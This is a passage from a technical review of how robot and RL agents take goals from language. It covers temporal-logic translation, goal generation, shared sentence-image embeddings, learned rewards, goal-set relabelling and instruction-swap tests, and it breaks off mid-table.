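Few users can write LTL, so most need their requests translated. Language models can do this, and several recent projects try to make their translations more dependable. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) imposes a grammar on the model's output, *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) provides a benchmark, and *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) is aimed at machines that must respond immediately.

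A grammatical formula can still fail to match what the user meant. For example, the obvious translation of "don't touch the cup until the ball is left of the block" is ¬cup U left, but in LTL this also requires the ball to be left of the block at some point. A user who only wanted to protect the cup would need (¬cup U left) ∨ G ¬cup, where ∨ means "or". If the ball doesn't start left of the block, a robot that never moves violates the first formula but satisfies the second.

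*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that people without training in formal methods have trouble spotting such errors. The study therefore has the language model explain briefly which part of the English corresponds to which part of the formula. It also discusses a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. Both might help with the cup, and a timeline would presumably show the ball arriving. But an explanation in English can be as ambiguous as the original request, and it is written by the same model that misread the request.

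Translating an instruction into a formula at least lets people find a misreading before the robot moves. If a policy acts directly on the sentence, they can see how it interpreted the instruction only from its behavior.

### Unseen combinations without an algebra

A policy that takes sentences as goals has no built-in rule for "and" or "then", so it must learn from examples what these words do. Jiang and colleagues' test with the word "red" showed how much performance can fall when a familiar word appears in a new position. Recent vision-language-action models handle far more language, but they also have trouble with new combinations.

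*How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) trained policies on single steps in a simulated kitchen and tested them on 18 longer tasks, such as preparing coffee, made up entirely of those steps. Given one instruction for the whole task, a policy trained on detailed descriptions of each movement completed 15 per cent of attempts, and one trained on ordinary task labels completed 13 per cent. Each figure comes from about 360 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

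Low scores like these don't prove that the policies misunderstood the instructions. A robot that understands a three-step instruction perfectly but manages each step 55 per cent of the time will complete all three only 17 per cent of the time. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) therefore pairs each combined instruction with its separate parts in the same physical scene, and counts the combined instruction only if the robot has carried out every part correctly on its own. *APT* (2026) also checks single tasks first, then compares a robot that receives two instructions one after the other with a robot that receives both in one sentence and has to work out where the first task ends.

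The kitchen's 15 per cent and the warehouse's 77 to 97 per cent are not a fair test of whether formulas are better. The warehouse robot picks up a crate by choosing a "pick up" action and has a program that detects when it is holding one, whereas the kitchen robot has to control an arm and judge from images what it has achieved. A fair comparison would give the same robot the same tasks both in natural language and as formulas, which none of these studies did.

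*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) gives a more direct reason to think that structure helps. It splits the loss of performance on new instructions into three components. The first arises because individual parts of the instructions are more or less common than in training, the second because familiar parts occur in new combinations, and the third because the robot meets different situations and needs different actions. A policy that handles one stage of the task at a time removes the second component, since it never receives the combination. An automaton does the same when it gives an agent one subgoal at a time, and Hu and colleagues' upper level did it with sentences. The drawback is the short-sightedness that Jackermeier and colleagues measured. A robot told only to go to purple can't take into account that it must go to green afterwards.

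## The case for translating instructions before acting

A sentence can be translated into a formula, a goal state, a reward function, or a list of numbers that a goal image could also have produced. Supporters of this approach want a separate component to interpret the instruction, so that a general controller trained with little or no language can control movement.

Myers and He argue for translating instructions before acting mainly because labelled recordings are scarce. A robot can practise reaching states without anyone describing them, and the web is full of captioned images, but few recordings show a robot at work with an accurate description attached. They therefore separate working out what an instruction refers to in the scene from carrying out the movements, since a robot can learn the two from different data.

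In *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation*, Colas, Akakzia and colleagues (2020) add that infants pursue goals before they can talk, whereas an agent whose policy takes sentences as input can't act without them. They also object that such an agent responds to a given instruction in much the same way each time, even when many different outcomes would satisfy it.

### Drawing a goal that fits the sentence

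Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, built an agent called DECSTR, which controls a simulated arm and three blocks. DECSTR describes a scene with nine yes-or-no facts, three about whether two blocks are close together and six about whether one block is above another. The arm can physically produce 35 of the 512 possible combinations. Each combination is still a small goal region, because two blocks can be close together anywhere on the table.

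The agent first learns to reach all 35 combinations without any language, choosing its own goals and using hindsight relabelling. A program then writes a sentence describing one change made in each attempt, such as "get red above green". A second network learns from 5,000 of these examples to produce a final combination that fits a given starting combination and sentence. Its output is partly random, so running it repeatedly on the same input gives different final combinations.

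On average, 16.7 combinations fit a given start and sentence, but the examples contained only 3.4 of them. In 100 draws, the network still found 93 per cent of the fitting combinations, and 97 per cent of its draws were correct. For sentences absent from its training, it found 90 per cent of the fitting combinations, and 99 per cent of its draws were correct.

To follow an instruction, DECSTR draws one combination and tries to reach it. If it fails, it draws another and tries again from the blocks' current positions. It succeeded 89 per cent of the time at the first attempt and 99 per cent within five. According to Colas and colleagues, it failed only when an earlier attempt had knocked the blocks out of reach. A comparison agent, whose policy took the sentences directly, succeeded 76 per cent of the time however many attempts it had, because it never learned to stack. On the instructions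 it could follow, the comparison agent produced an average of 4.2 different combinations in 50 repetitions, compared with 17.1 for DECSTR.

The comparison may unfairly favour DECSTR. Akakzia and colleagues report 14,000 training episodes for the comparison agent, while DECSTR needed about 1.2 million to reach 95 per cent success on its own goals. Unless they counted episodes differently for the two agents, the comparison agent might have learned to stack with more practice. The difference in the variety of outcomes is harder to explain by a lack of training, because it was measured on instructions that both agents could follow.

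The draws also make "and", "or" and "not" easy to handle. The agent collects a set of combinations for each sentence and takes the intersection, union or complement, as in the set version of the Boolean Task Algebra. A network lists the members of each region, which a person had to do in that algebra. On random logical expressions, the agent succeeded 74 per cent of the time at the first attempt and 94 per cent within five. The drawback of learning the skills first is that a teacher can't use language to help the agent learn them, as *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out.

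### Searching for a scene that matches the text

DECSTR needs a program that describes what the agent has done, using a set of 102 sentences. In *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) replaced this program with a model trained on captioned images from the web. Such a model converts each image or text into a list of numbers, and the lists for an image and a fitting caption are similar.

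They worked with a simulated humanoid and a cube. A configuration q records the positions of the body parts and the cube but not their speeds. To score q against a text x, a program draws the scene from three angles and averages the similarities:

S(q, x) = average over views k of [ image(viewₖ(q)) · text(x) ]

The three views matter because when the search used only the front view, it chose a scene for "holding a blue box" in which the box appeared to be in the humanoid's hands but was some distance away.

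The search proceeds in four steps:

1. Before any instruction arrives, the system computes the image lists for 2.5 million varied configurations.
2. Given a text, it finds the best matches among them, which takes about 0.03 seconds.
3. It can then adjust the best 256 little by little to raise their scores. This takes 2.8 seconds and uses a small network that imitates the slow image model.
4. It can also rescore the results with the full model, which takes another 21 seconds, and keep the best one.

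A goal-conditioned policy then moves the humanoid into the chosen configuration. It learned by reaching configurations from the same collection and never received any text. Cachet and colleagues compared this system with a policy that took the text directly and learned from a reward based on the same similarity score. The system that searched first scored higher on 205 of 256 tasks, such as "sitting on top of a box". The text policy had not trained on any of those 205 tasks.

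The measure was the model's own similarity score, so the result doesn't show how often a person would have accepted the pose. The choice of practice goals matters, since the system did worse than the text-driven policy when its goals came from random movements instead of the varied collection. Separating the steps also makes failures easier to diagnose, because a researcher can check the chosen configuration to see whether the search or the controller was at fault.

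### What an agent loses by choosing one state

Once a system has picked one state from a goal region, the controller has an exact target again, so it can train on unlabelled experience and use the distance to that target as its reward. Cachet and colleagues found that plain distance to a configuration varied much more smoothly than the similarity score, which probably made it easier to learn from.

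But the chosen state may be much harder to reach than others that also satisfy the instruction. In the earlier grid example, the nearest state with the ball left of the block is two moves from the starting arrangement, while a state drawn at random from the region is at least 6.4 moves away on average.

An agent could reduce this drawback by drawing several states and using the controller's value function, V(s, g), to pick the one that is easiest to reach. Neither system does this. DECSTR pursues whichever state it draws, and the humanoid gets the configuration that best matches the text, which Cachet and colleagues admit is sometimes hard to reach. A better choice also wouldn't help in the two-tray example, where an agent has to aim for both at once.

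Akakzia and colleagues measured the trade-off by training a version of their agent, DECSTR, on exact block coordinates drawn at random from those that satisfied the chosen combination. This version reached 95 per cent success after 708,000 episodes, compared with 1,238,000 for DECSTR. They attribute the faster learning to denser feedback from relabelling exact targets, though this version also got partial reward for each block it placed correctly. However, it moved blocks about 26 cm further and took about 13 more steps to reach its goals than DECSTR, which could stop at the first arrangement that satisfied the nine facts.

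Coordinates were also much harder to generate from sentences. The network that produced them found at most 6 per cent of the combinations that fit a sentence, and none for new sentences. Akakzia and colleagues trained it to minimise squared error, which may have worsened the results, because the average of several good targets can be a bad one. If a block may go on either side of another, the average of the two positions is where the other block already is.

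### Giving sentences and images the same representation

A system can avoid choosing a goal state by translating sentences and goal images into a shared representation. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) had people steer a simulated arm around a playroom, opening drawers and moving blocks as they liked. A program cut the recordings into windows of one or two seconds and used the last image of each as its goal. Less than 1 per cent of the data needed a language label. For those windows, annotators wrote an instruction that would take the robot from the first frame to the last.

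One network turns a goal image into a list of numbers, z, and another turns a sentence into a list of the same length. A single policy, π(a | s, z), learns to imitate the recorded actions given either list. It learns most of its movement from the goal images, and the labelled windows train the second network to produce lists that the policy can use. The table gives success rates from camera images on 18 tasks and on chains of four tasks.

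| Training and input | Single tasks | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled demonstrations of the tasks, sentences | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Same amount of free play, sentences | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| All the free play, sentences | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| The same, with a pretrained language model | 74.1% | 61.8% |

The first two rows show that the extra data explain only part of the improvement. Free play helped even when the amount of data was the same, probably because it included more varied situations and recoveries from mistakes. With all the data, agents given sentences did about as well as agents given goal images, which reached 66.4 per cent on single tasks.

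This method doesn't require a sentence and an image of the same task to produce similar lists. Myers and He add this requirement in their system, GRIF. They also compare the sentence with a pair of images, one taken before the task and one after, because an instruction such as "move the pan to the left" describes a change. A photograph of the pan in its final position doesn't show where it started.

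Let C(s, g, ℓ) be the similarity between the list for sentence ℓ and the list for start image s and goal image g. For each labelled recording, training minimises

−log [ exp(C(s, g, ℓ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(C(sᵢ, gᵢ, ℓ)/τ) ]

The sum covers the correct pair and pairs from other recordings, and τ controls how sharply training separates them. A second term compares one pair with many sentences in the same way. At first, the networks learned only to match sentences to scenes containing the right objects. He and Myers therefore took many of the wrong pairs from the same scene, so that the networks had to attend to what had changed.

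They tested the system on a real arm with 15 instructions. Averaged over these tasks, it succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for their version of Lynch and Sermanet's method. A policy cloned from the labelled recordings alone never succeeded. They also tested reduced versions on eight of the tasks, with these average success rates:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 74% |
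| Without the 47,000 unlabelled recordings | 48% |
| Sentence compared with the goal image only | 41% |
| Without a pretrained vision-language model | 8% |

He and Myers say the version that used only the goal image failed almost completely, but it scored 41 per cent, which is much better than that. The pretrained model made the largest difference, so much of the system's ability to understand language comes from captioned web images. The unlabelled recordings mainly improved how it handled objects.

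The shared code still reduces a goal region to one point. Akakzia and colleagues object that this leaves the agent with no alternative to try after a failure. But the code can keep what many successful changes have in common without specifying the details, so the agent doesn't have to aim for one specific image. The code can't easily represent instructions about manner, such as "pour the water slowly", because two images don't show how fast the water moved.

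### Turning the sentence into a reward

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, translate the sentence into a reward function rather than a policy. The reward for "go to the fruit bowl" only has to detect a fruit bowl in what the agent sees, and fruit bowls look much the same in every house, whereas a policy has to produce a route, which differs from house to house. The reward should therefore transfer better to new houses, as long as the agent can work out the route after it arrives.

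They learned the reward by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. It assumes that a demonstrator follows a path τ with probability proportional to exp(r(τ)), where r(τ) is the path's total reward. Training repeatedly computes the best policy for the current reward and compares its behaviour with the demonstrations. If the demonstrators spend 30 per cent of their steps beside the bowl and the current policy spends only 5 per cent, training raises the reward for what an agent sees there and lowers it for places the policy visits more often than the demonstrators do.

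The agents operated in 76 simulated houses and received commands of the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". During training, Fu and colleagues had a complete map of each house, so they could calculate the best policy exactly. The table gives success rates.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40% | 20% | 9% |
| Learned reward, route calculated from a map | 67% | 52% | 36% |
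| Learned reward, route learned by trial and error | 8% | 8% | 8% |

With a map of the new house, the learned reward did about four times as well as the cloned policy, but without a map the advantage disappeared, mainly because the agent almost never reached the goal by chance. Even with a reward trained directly on the correct values, an agent learning by trial and error succeeded only 9 per cent of the time in new houses. Extra hints calculated from the map raised that to 58 per cent, but with the reward learned from demonstrations the agent reached only 15 per cent with the same hints, so errors in the learned reward mattered too. One common error was rewarding the agent for carrying an object to its destination without putting it down.

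Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, removed the need for a map and used human-written instructions averaging 29 words. Their agent moves through photographs of real buildings and succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the right place. One network learns to distinguish the demonstrators' steps from the agent's, and its output provides the reward. Another generates instructions for paths the agent has taken, for use in relabelling.

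In buildings not used for training, behaviour cloning succeeded 30.0 per cent of the time and the basic version of the method 30.8 per cent, so learning a reward made almost no difference by itself. Relabelling raised the rate to 35.7 per cent. The agent then practised in the new buildings without human demonstrations or instructions. It explored with a policy that did not use instructions, wrote descriptions of 15,000 paths and trained on them, which raised success to 49.1 per cent.

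This fits the argument for rewards, since the agent improved most when it could practise in the new place. The relabelling results also differ from those of Andrychowicz and colleagues. Relabelling only the policy's examples hardly helped. The reward network also had to be trained on the relabelled paths, because otherwise its rewards for unfamiliar instructions were inaccurate. Later systems often get their rewards from programs written by language models, or from vision-language models used as judges, and rewards from either source can be wrong.

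### Generated subgoal images

Image generators have made it practical to translate an instruction into a picture of the finished task. The generator edits the robot's current camera image, so it tends to leave unrelated objects, such as a coffee cup, where they are. The resulting picture is therefore more likely than a random draw from the goal region to show a state close to the current one.

Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, measured how useful such pictures are to a robot. Their method, SGE-Goal, marks where the relevant objects are, predicts where they should end up, and then draws the new image. Training penalises changes outside those areas. They gave the images and the instruction to an existing policy on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark.

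| Goal image | One step | Five steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Real image of the finished step | 73.6% | not tested |
| SGE-Goal | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| SGE-Goal's image editor before training | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| None, instruction only | 59.0% | 0.2% |

For a single step, the generated images were nearly as good as real ones. The untrained editor's images were worse than no image at all, so a bad translation can mislead a policy that would have managed with the words alone. Across nine image generators, success correlated strongly with whether the picture showed the right object (a rank correlation of 0.98) in the right place (0.92), but hardly at all with how realistic the picture looked (0.03).

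The results were weaker in other tests. With a second policy, SGE-Goal's images led to 29 per cent success on single steps, compared with 39 per cent for real images. In a simulator designed to predict the performance of real robots, Gemini's images led to 12 successes in 96 attempts, compared with 10 for SGE-Goal's. Chatterjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot. Each image takes about 10 seconds to produce.

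Other recent systems use generated images at different stages. *GIFT* (2026) edits the first camera image to show the instruction completed, then uses the edited image to fine-tune a policy. *PILOT* (2026) predicts a series of intermediate images for a real robot arm. It then uses a learned model of the robot's surroundings to search for actions that lead to each image in turn, starting from actions suggested by a trained policy.

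Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images alongside the words. An instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should hold the handle, but an image from the wrist camera's viewpoint can. A separate model generates images of the desired near future from several camera views, and replaces them whenever the instruction changes or after four seconds. The policy trained on both real and generated images so that it would learn to tolerate the generator's mistakes. The images improved its performance on unusual instructions, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate".

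The robot never follows one picture for long because the pictures are replaced frequently. The policy also receives the original instruction and a label for the desired speed, which give it some information that a picture can't show about how to perform the task.

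## Whether goal regions make control easier to learn

More end states satisfy an instruction than a photograph, but a network has to learn to read the instruction's words. Either difference could explain why a robot does better with instructions. If it does worse, it may be handling the wider goal well but the language badly. Researchers can separate the two effects by widening the goal without using words, or by expressing the same goal region in several forms.

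In experiments of this kind, agents mostly learn control more easily with wider goals when an exact target would also fix many variables that don't matter to the task. There is little evidence from these experiments that using words makes control easier. Jiang and colleagues had already found in 2019 that an agent did at least as well when each instruction was given as a single number as when it was given as a sentence.

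### Widening the goal without words

Vélez García and colleagues changed which parts of the state counted and left language out altogether. Their method, Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling, trains on their lists of ones and zeros, which they call queries. With a query q and a tolerance ε, a state s′ matches a reference state g if

(1/n) · Σ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where n is the number of ones in q. Suppose the state lists two coordinates for a ball and two for the gripper. The reference state is (3, 2, 7, 5), the robot ends up at (3.1, 2, 1, 9), and ε is 0.01. If q is (1, 1, 0, 0), only the ball counts. The error is 0.005, so the robot has succeeded. If q is all ones, the error is 13 and the robot has failed, although the ball is in the same place.

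In the task with one cube, the state has 28 numbers. Each recorded state therefore belongs to more than 268 million goal sets, one for every query with at least one 1, and is an example of success for all of them. Training samples from these sets:

1. The algorithm takes one step from a recording and picks a reference state, often a later state from the same recording.
2. It draws a random query. Some queries mark every number and some mark scattered numbers, but most mark one to four blocks of neighbouring numbers.
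3. It replaces the numbers marked 0 with learned placeholders wherever the network compares the current state with the goal. The network also receives the complete current state, so it still knows where the arm is.
4. It applies the formula to decide whether the robot has reached the goal, and the learner then updates its network in the usual way.

Vélez García and colleagues added this method to five learning algorithms and tested them on eight tasks from OGBench. One imitates the recordings, one is contrastive reinforcement learning, and three estimate values or distances. They compared goal sets with exact states and with goals containing only the variables that the task's success check uses. A person had to select those variables before training. The table averages the results over the five algorithms.

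| Tasks | Exact state | Goal sets | Hand-chosen variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 44.5% | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Two cubes | 6.0% | 30.8% | 38.2% |
| Scene with several objects | 21.6% | 35.8% | 43.2% |
| Point in a maze | 47.2% | 47.5% | 47.6% |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 55.4% | 49.8% | 80.0% |

Across all the tasks with objects, goal sets raised average success from 24.5 to 55.0 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent for hand-chosen variables. All the agents had to pass the same success check, so the improvement didn't come from a more lenient test. The point mazes served as a control because a point's state is just its position, with no irrelevant variables to drop. The three kinds of goal did equally well there, which is good evidence that the gains elsewhere came from dropping irrelevant variables.

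The size of the gain from goal sets is less certain. To save computing time, Vélez García and colleagues trained for a fifth of the usual number of updates, with larger batches. Their best exact-state agent moved a single cube successfully 56 per cent of the time on the standard recordings, compared with 68 per cent for Park and colleagues' best agent. Longer training might narrow the gap between exact states and goal sets, but probably wouldn't close it, since three of the five algorithms exceeded 90 per cent with goal sets.

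The four-legged robot did worse with goal sets on average, even though its state includes many joint angles and speeds that don't matter for reaching a place. One algorithm fell from 82 to 54 per cent and another from 61 to 30, while the imitation algorithm rose from 18 to 44. The random queries may partly explain the lower average. Each block covers at least 15 per cent of the state, but a position in the maze is only two numbers, so the network rarely practised the query used in the test. When Vélez García and colleagues drew queries that followed physical categories, such as the robot's pose, the average for this maze rose to about 68 per cent. These queries did not change the average on the tasks with objects.

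### Goals made of facts

In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner compared full and partial goals in planning problems, where a state is a set of facts such as "block 1 is on block 2". Suppose the goal is a tower of blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4, from top to bottom, and the agent builds something else. The table gives three ways to relabel the attempt and the share of test problems that agents trained with each one solved.

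| Relabelling | New goal | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | Every fact that is true at the end, including which blocks are on the table | 51.0% |
| Subset | The largest part of the original goal that came true, such as 2 on 3 and 3 on 4 | 82.4% |
| Lifted | The largest part of the same structure built from any blocks, such as 7 on 5 and 5 on 9 | 78.6% |

"Lifted" means the algorithm replaces the names in the goal with variables. It looks for blocks that fit the resulting pattern, then stores the new goal with those blocks' names.

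The 1,500 test problems were larger than those used in training. For example, agents trained on up to 14 blocks had to stack between 20 and 50. LAMA, an established planning program, solved 80.8 per cent of the same problems, although, unlike the agents, it could backtrack.

With subset and lifted relabelling, the goals became harder as the agent improved, whereas full-state goals are large from the start. Early in training, the agent can build only small pieces of a tower, so it practises those, and it gets larger pieces as goals once it can build them.

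However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. Test goals were always short lists of facts, which look more like partial goals than full states, so the agents may have benefited partly from practising on goals like those in the test. A maze experiment suggests that this matters. The goal was a single fact, the agent's location, so subset relabelling had no smaller part to use, and it produced no successful attempts in 120 hours of training. Lifted relabelling replaced the intended location with the one the agent had reached, and its agents learned to solve every test maze. Both kinds of goal were equally wide, so the whole difference came from which goal the algorithm chose for relabelling.

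### Learning about 512 goals from every step

Since goal regions overlap, an agent can learn about many of them from one step. Matthews and colleagues measured how much this helps in Craftax by comparing agents that learn about one or a few goals per step with an agent that learns about all 512. None of their Craftax agents had exact targets, so the experiment doesn't compare goal regions with single goal states.

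The all-goals network outputs a table with a row for each goal and a column for each action. After every step, a program checks which goals the new state satisfies. In the column for the action just taken, the target is 1 for each goal that is now satisfied. For every other goal, it is γ times the highest value in that goal's row for the new state. One pass through the network updates all the rows. To pursue a goal, the agent takes the action with the highest value in that goal's row.

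In a smaller version of the game with 136 goals, learning about every goal at once gave little advantage. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, did well by learning only about the goal it was pursuing. In the full game, agents of this type did poorly, hindsight relabelling helped slightly, and the all-goals network did much better.

But the all-goals network did worse than the simpler agents on many easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the network's design. An ordinary goal-conditioned network receives the goal along with the state, so it can use all its computation for that goal. The all-goals network has to compute outputs for 512 goals, and the agent uses the output for only one of them.

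The solution was to train the all-goals network and the ordinary network on the same experience. In one version, the agent added 0.3 times the all-goals network's values to 0.7 times the ordinary network's values and picked the action with the highest total. When the goal was to have one piece of coal, the all-goals network learned a mediocre strategy early on. Its successes gave the ordinary network examples to learn from, and the ordinary network then overtook it. Trained alone, the ordinary network never learned to reach this goal. The combined agents did well on hard goals while still reaching the easy ones, and the best of them used PPO for the ordinary network.

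All this depends on a program that can check 512 goals after every step, which is easy in a game. If checking that many is impractical, the agent can learn from fewer. The version that mixes the two networks' values did about as well when each update covered a random 60 per cent of the goals.

### Goal images against instructions

Two studies that gave robots both instructions and goal images got opposite results. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) found that instructions beat goal images by about 30 percentage points. *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) reported a 25 per cent higher success rate with goal images than with instructions.

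Nair and colleagues made their comparison in simulation, with a robot arm, a drawer, a tap and two mugs. The arm first made 50,000 attempts with random movements, and a program labelled what happened in each. From these labels, a network learned to judge whether the change between two images completed an instruction. A planner then predicted the outcomes of many movements and chose those whose outcomes the network scored highest. This method succeeded 56 per cent of the time on six tasks, such as turning the tap left or pushing the black mug right.

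For goal images, the planner instead searched for movements whose predicted outcome resembled the image. When it compared pixels, the arm did about as badly as one moving at random, because the planner optimized for the arm's position in the image rather than the positions of the objects. A general-purpose measure of visual similarity worked better, but performance was still about 30 points lower than with instructions.

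The comparison was uneven because the system had learned from thousands of examples what counted as success for instructions, but relied on a ready-made distance measure for images. A learned check for images might also have ignored the robot's arm. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against scoring a robot by its overall resemblance to a picture, but only weak evidence that instructions make better goals than images. Nair and colleagues achieved 66 per cent success across five instructions on a real robot, but they didn't test goal images there.

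Ghosh and colleagues compared language instructions and goal images on a real robot arm. Their policy, Octo, learned by imitating 800,000 demonstrations. In training it received either an instruction or an image from later in the same demonstration, so it could work with both. Octo learns what demonstrators did before the scene looked like the goal image, and never measures its distance from that image. Details such as exactly where an object rests can help it decide where to move.

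Ghosh and colleagues think images did better because they contain more information about how to do the task. They also point out that only 56 per cent of the training data had instructions, so Octo had less training with language. The advantage is uncertain because they tested only two instructions on each robot, ten times each. Lynch and Sermanet's simulated arm, which also learned by imitation, did about equally well with sentences and images.

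The results are compatible because Nair and colleagues' planner had to reproduce the image, including its nuisance variables, while Octo could use the image as a guide without matching it exactly. In Nair and colleagues' tasks, the mug could end up anywhere to the right.

*Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings* (Hamm, 2026) made a more controlled comparison, again in simulation. An arm had to open or close a drawer, move a block or push a cylinder, or do two of these tasks in a row. It learned by contrastive reinforcement learning from images encoded as vectors by CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Hamm gave the goal as an image, a sentence, a list of true-or-false facts or a coarse grid of object positions. The sentence and the list of facts contained the same information, so they described the same goal region.

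| Form of the goal | One goal for the whole task | One goal per skill | One goal per phase of a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Sentence | 48% | 58% | 52% |
| List of facts | 35% | 52% | 50% |
| Grid of positions | 37% | 50% | 34% |

These figures are averages over two trained models, each taken at its best point in training, so they overstate every method's performance. When one goal had to cover the whole task, the sentence still did better than the list of facts, at 48 per cent to 35. The width of the goal region can't explain this difference. CLIP's encoding of the facts evidently suited the policy better than a bare list.

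The gap between images and sentences is also weak evidence against wider goals. CLIP handled the simulated scenes poorly. Given a picture of a goal, it picked the matching sentence about as often as chance. Hamm also trained the policies on images first, then froze part of the network before training on sentences. For one of the two models, a policy trained on sentences from the start succeeded 56 per cent of the time with whole-task goals, compared with 45 per cent for the frozen version.

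The best form also depended on the task. Closing the drawer required only one fact to change, and the list of facts and the grid reached 80 and 90 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the sentence. For placing a block precisely, the list reached 8 per cent, the grid 20, the sentence 38 and the image 45.

### The costs of a wider choice of goals

A network that accepts many goals has more to learn than one that accepts few, and what it learns about one goal can interfere with what it learns about another. Vélez García and colleagues tested this by training a single network on the one-cube task and changing only the query. The table compares this network with one trained on exact states.

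| What has to match | Exact-state network | Goal-set network |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube orientation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and orientation | 52% | 29% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position, orientation and opening | 59% | 85% |

The goal-set network did much better than the exact-state network on most queries, but when a query specified both the cube's position and its orientation, its success rate was little more than half the exact-state network's. A perfect agent never does worse with a wider goal, so the loss must come from learning. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the recordings may contain too few useful examples, or that the two requirements interfere with each other.

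The number of goals also matters in Craftax. Matthews and colleagues found that the PPO agent's average success fell steadily as the goal list grew, while the all-goals network levelled off beyond about 150 goals. A longer list sometimes helped, because easier goals led the agent towards harder ones. Both agents were better at making a stone pickaxe when they also had a moderate number of other goals to practise.

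Even an agent that learns from everything it sees has trouble with rare goals, because it has to reach a goal at least occasionally to learn it. After a billion steps in the full game, one of the combined agents still had a success rate of 0.00 on about two thirds of the 512 goals. It obtained one piece of coal 57 per cent of the time, two pieces 23 per cent and four pieces 1 per cent. A reader can't tell from a goal's wording how rare it is. The agent succeeded 81 per cent of the time when the goal was to have exactly two arrows but only 1 per cent when it was to have exactly one, presumably because the game produces arrows in pairs.

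Ståhlberg and Geffner found the same difficulty in a delivery problem where a truck must take several packages to one place but can carry only one at a time. Random exploration sometimes delivers one package but hardly ever several. With subset or lifted relabelling, the agents learned to deliver one package, but the best solved only 11 or 12 of the 100 test problems.

Partial goals can also teach an agent to count harmful behaviour as success. In another of their problems, the agent makes sandwiches for a group of children, some of whom can't eat gluten. If it uses up the gluten-free ingredients on the other children, it can no longer feed everyone. Relabelling still records a success, because some of the children have eaten, and the agent gets no examples of how to avoid running out.

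## Whether trained robots act on the words they are given

Every instruction defines a goal region in principle, but it works as the robot's goal only if a different instruction would change what the robot does. An *instruction-swap test* checks this by changing only the instruction, not the scene, and observing whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. In one test from October 2026, robot policies went for the object named in the old instruction nearly every time. In another test a month later, similar policies usually did the new task and never did the old one. Both results are probably right, and the training data explain most of the difference.

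### Why ordinary success rates can't settle it

Suppose every demonstration with a can and an open drawer shows a person putting the can in the drawer. A policy trained to imitate these demonstrations receives the instruction "put the can in the drawer", but it could predict every movement from the camera images alone. If the test pairs the same scenes with the same instructions, a policy that doesn't use the instruction scores as well as one that does.

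Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how well a policy can perform without instructions. They trained one model with instructions and another of the same design with images only. The table gives their success rates on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, and on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark with four suites of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm.

| Benchmark | Images only | Images and instruction |
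|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, and the model without instructions did the right task about as often as it would have by guessing. In the other three LIBERO suites, each scene has only one task. A model trained with instructions may still use them there, but its high score isn't evidence that it does.

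Lian and colleagues explain the problem with an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side measures how much the instruction ℓ helps to predict the action a once the scene v is known. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about ℓ that remains once v is known. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, the right-hand side is zero, and a policy cannot learn from the demonstrations what the words add.

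*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity to compare datasets. A scene with K equally common tasks has log₂ K bits of uncertainty, so a scene with one task has 0 bits and a scene with 16 has 4. LIBERO's four suites average 0.88 bits. About 0.83 bits of that comes from LIBERO-Goal, which makes up a quarter of the tasks and has 10 tasks in the same scene, or log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

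### Asking for a different object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) swapped the instructions given to four policies. Two, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are VLAs. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are *world-action models*, which also learn to predict future camera images. With the original instructions, all four completed at least 98 per cent of LIBERO-Object episodes.

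Each LIBERO-Object scene contains six objects and a basket. The test might replace "ketchup" with "milk" in the instruction "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The milk was visible, within reach and present in the training data. Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the robot clearly went for and whether it finished the task. They repeated the test with the two VLAs on real robots, in six scenes with six objects each.

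| Policy | Went for requested object | Finished requested task | Went for old target | Finished old task |
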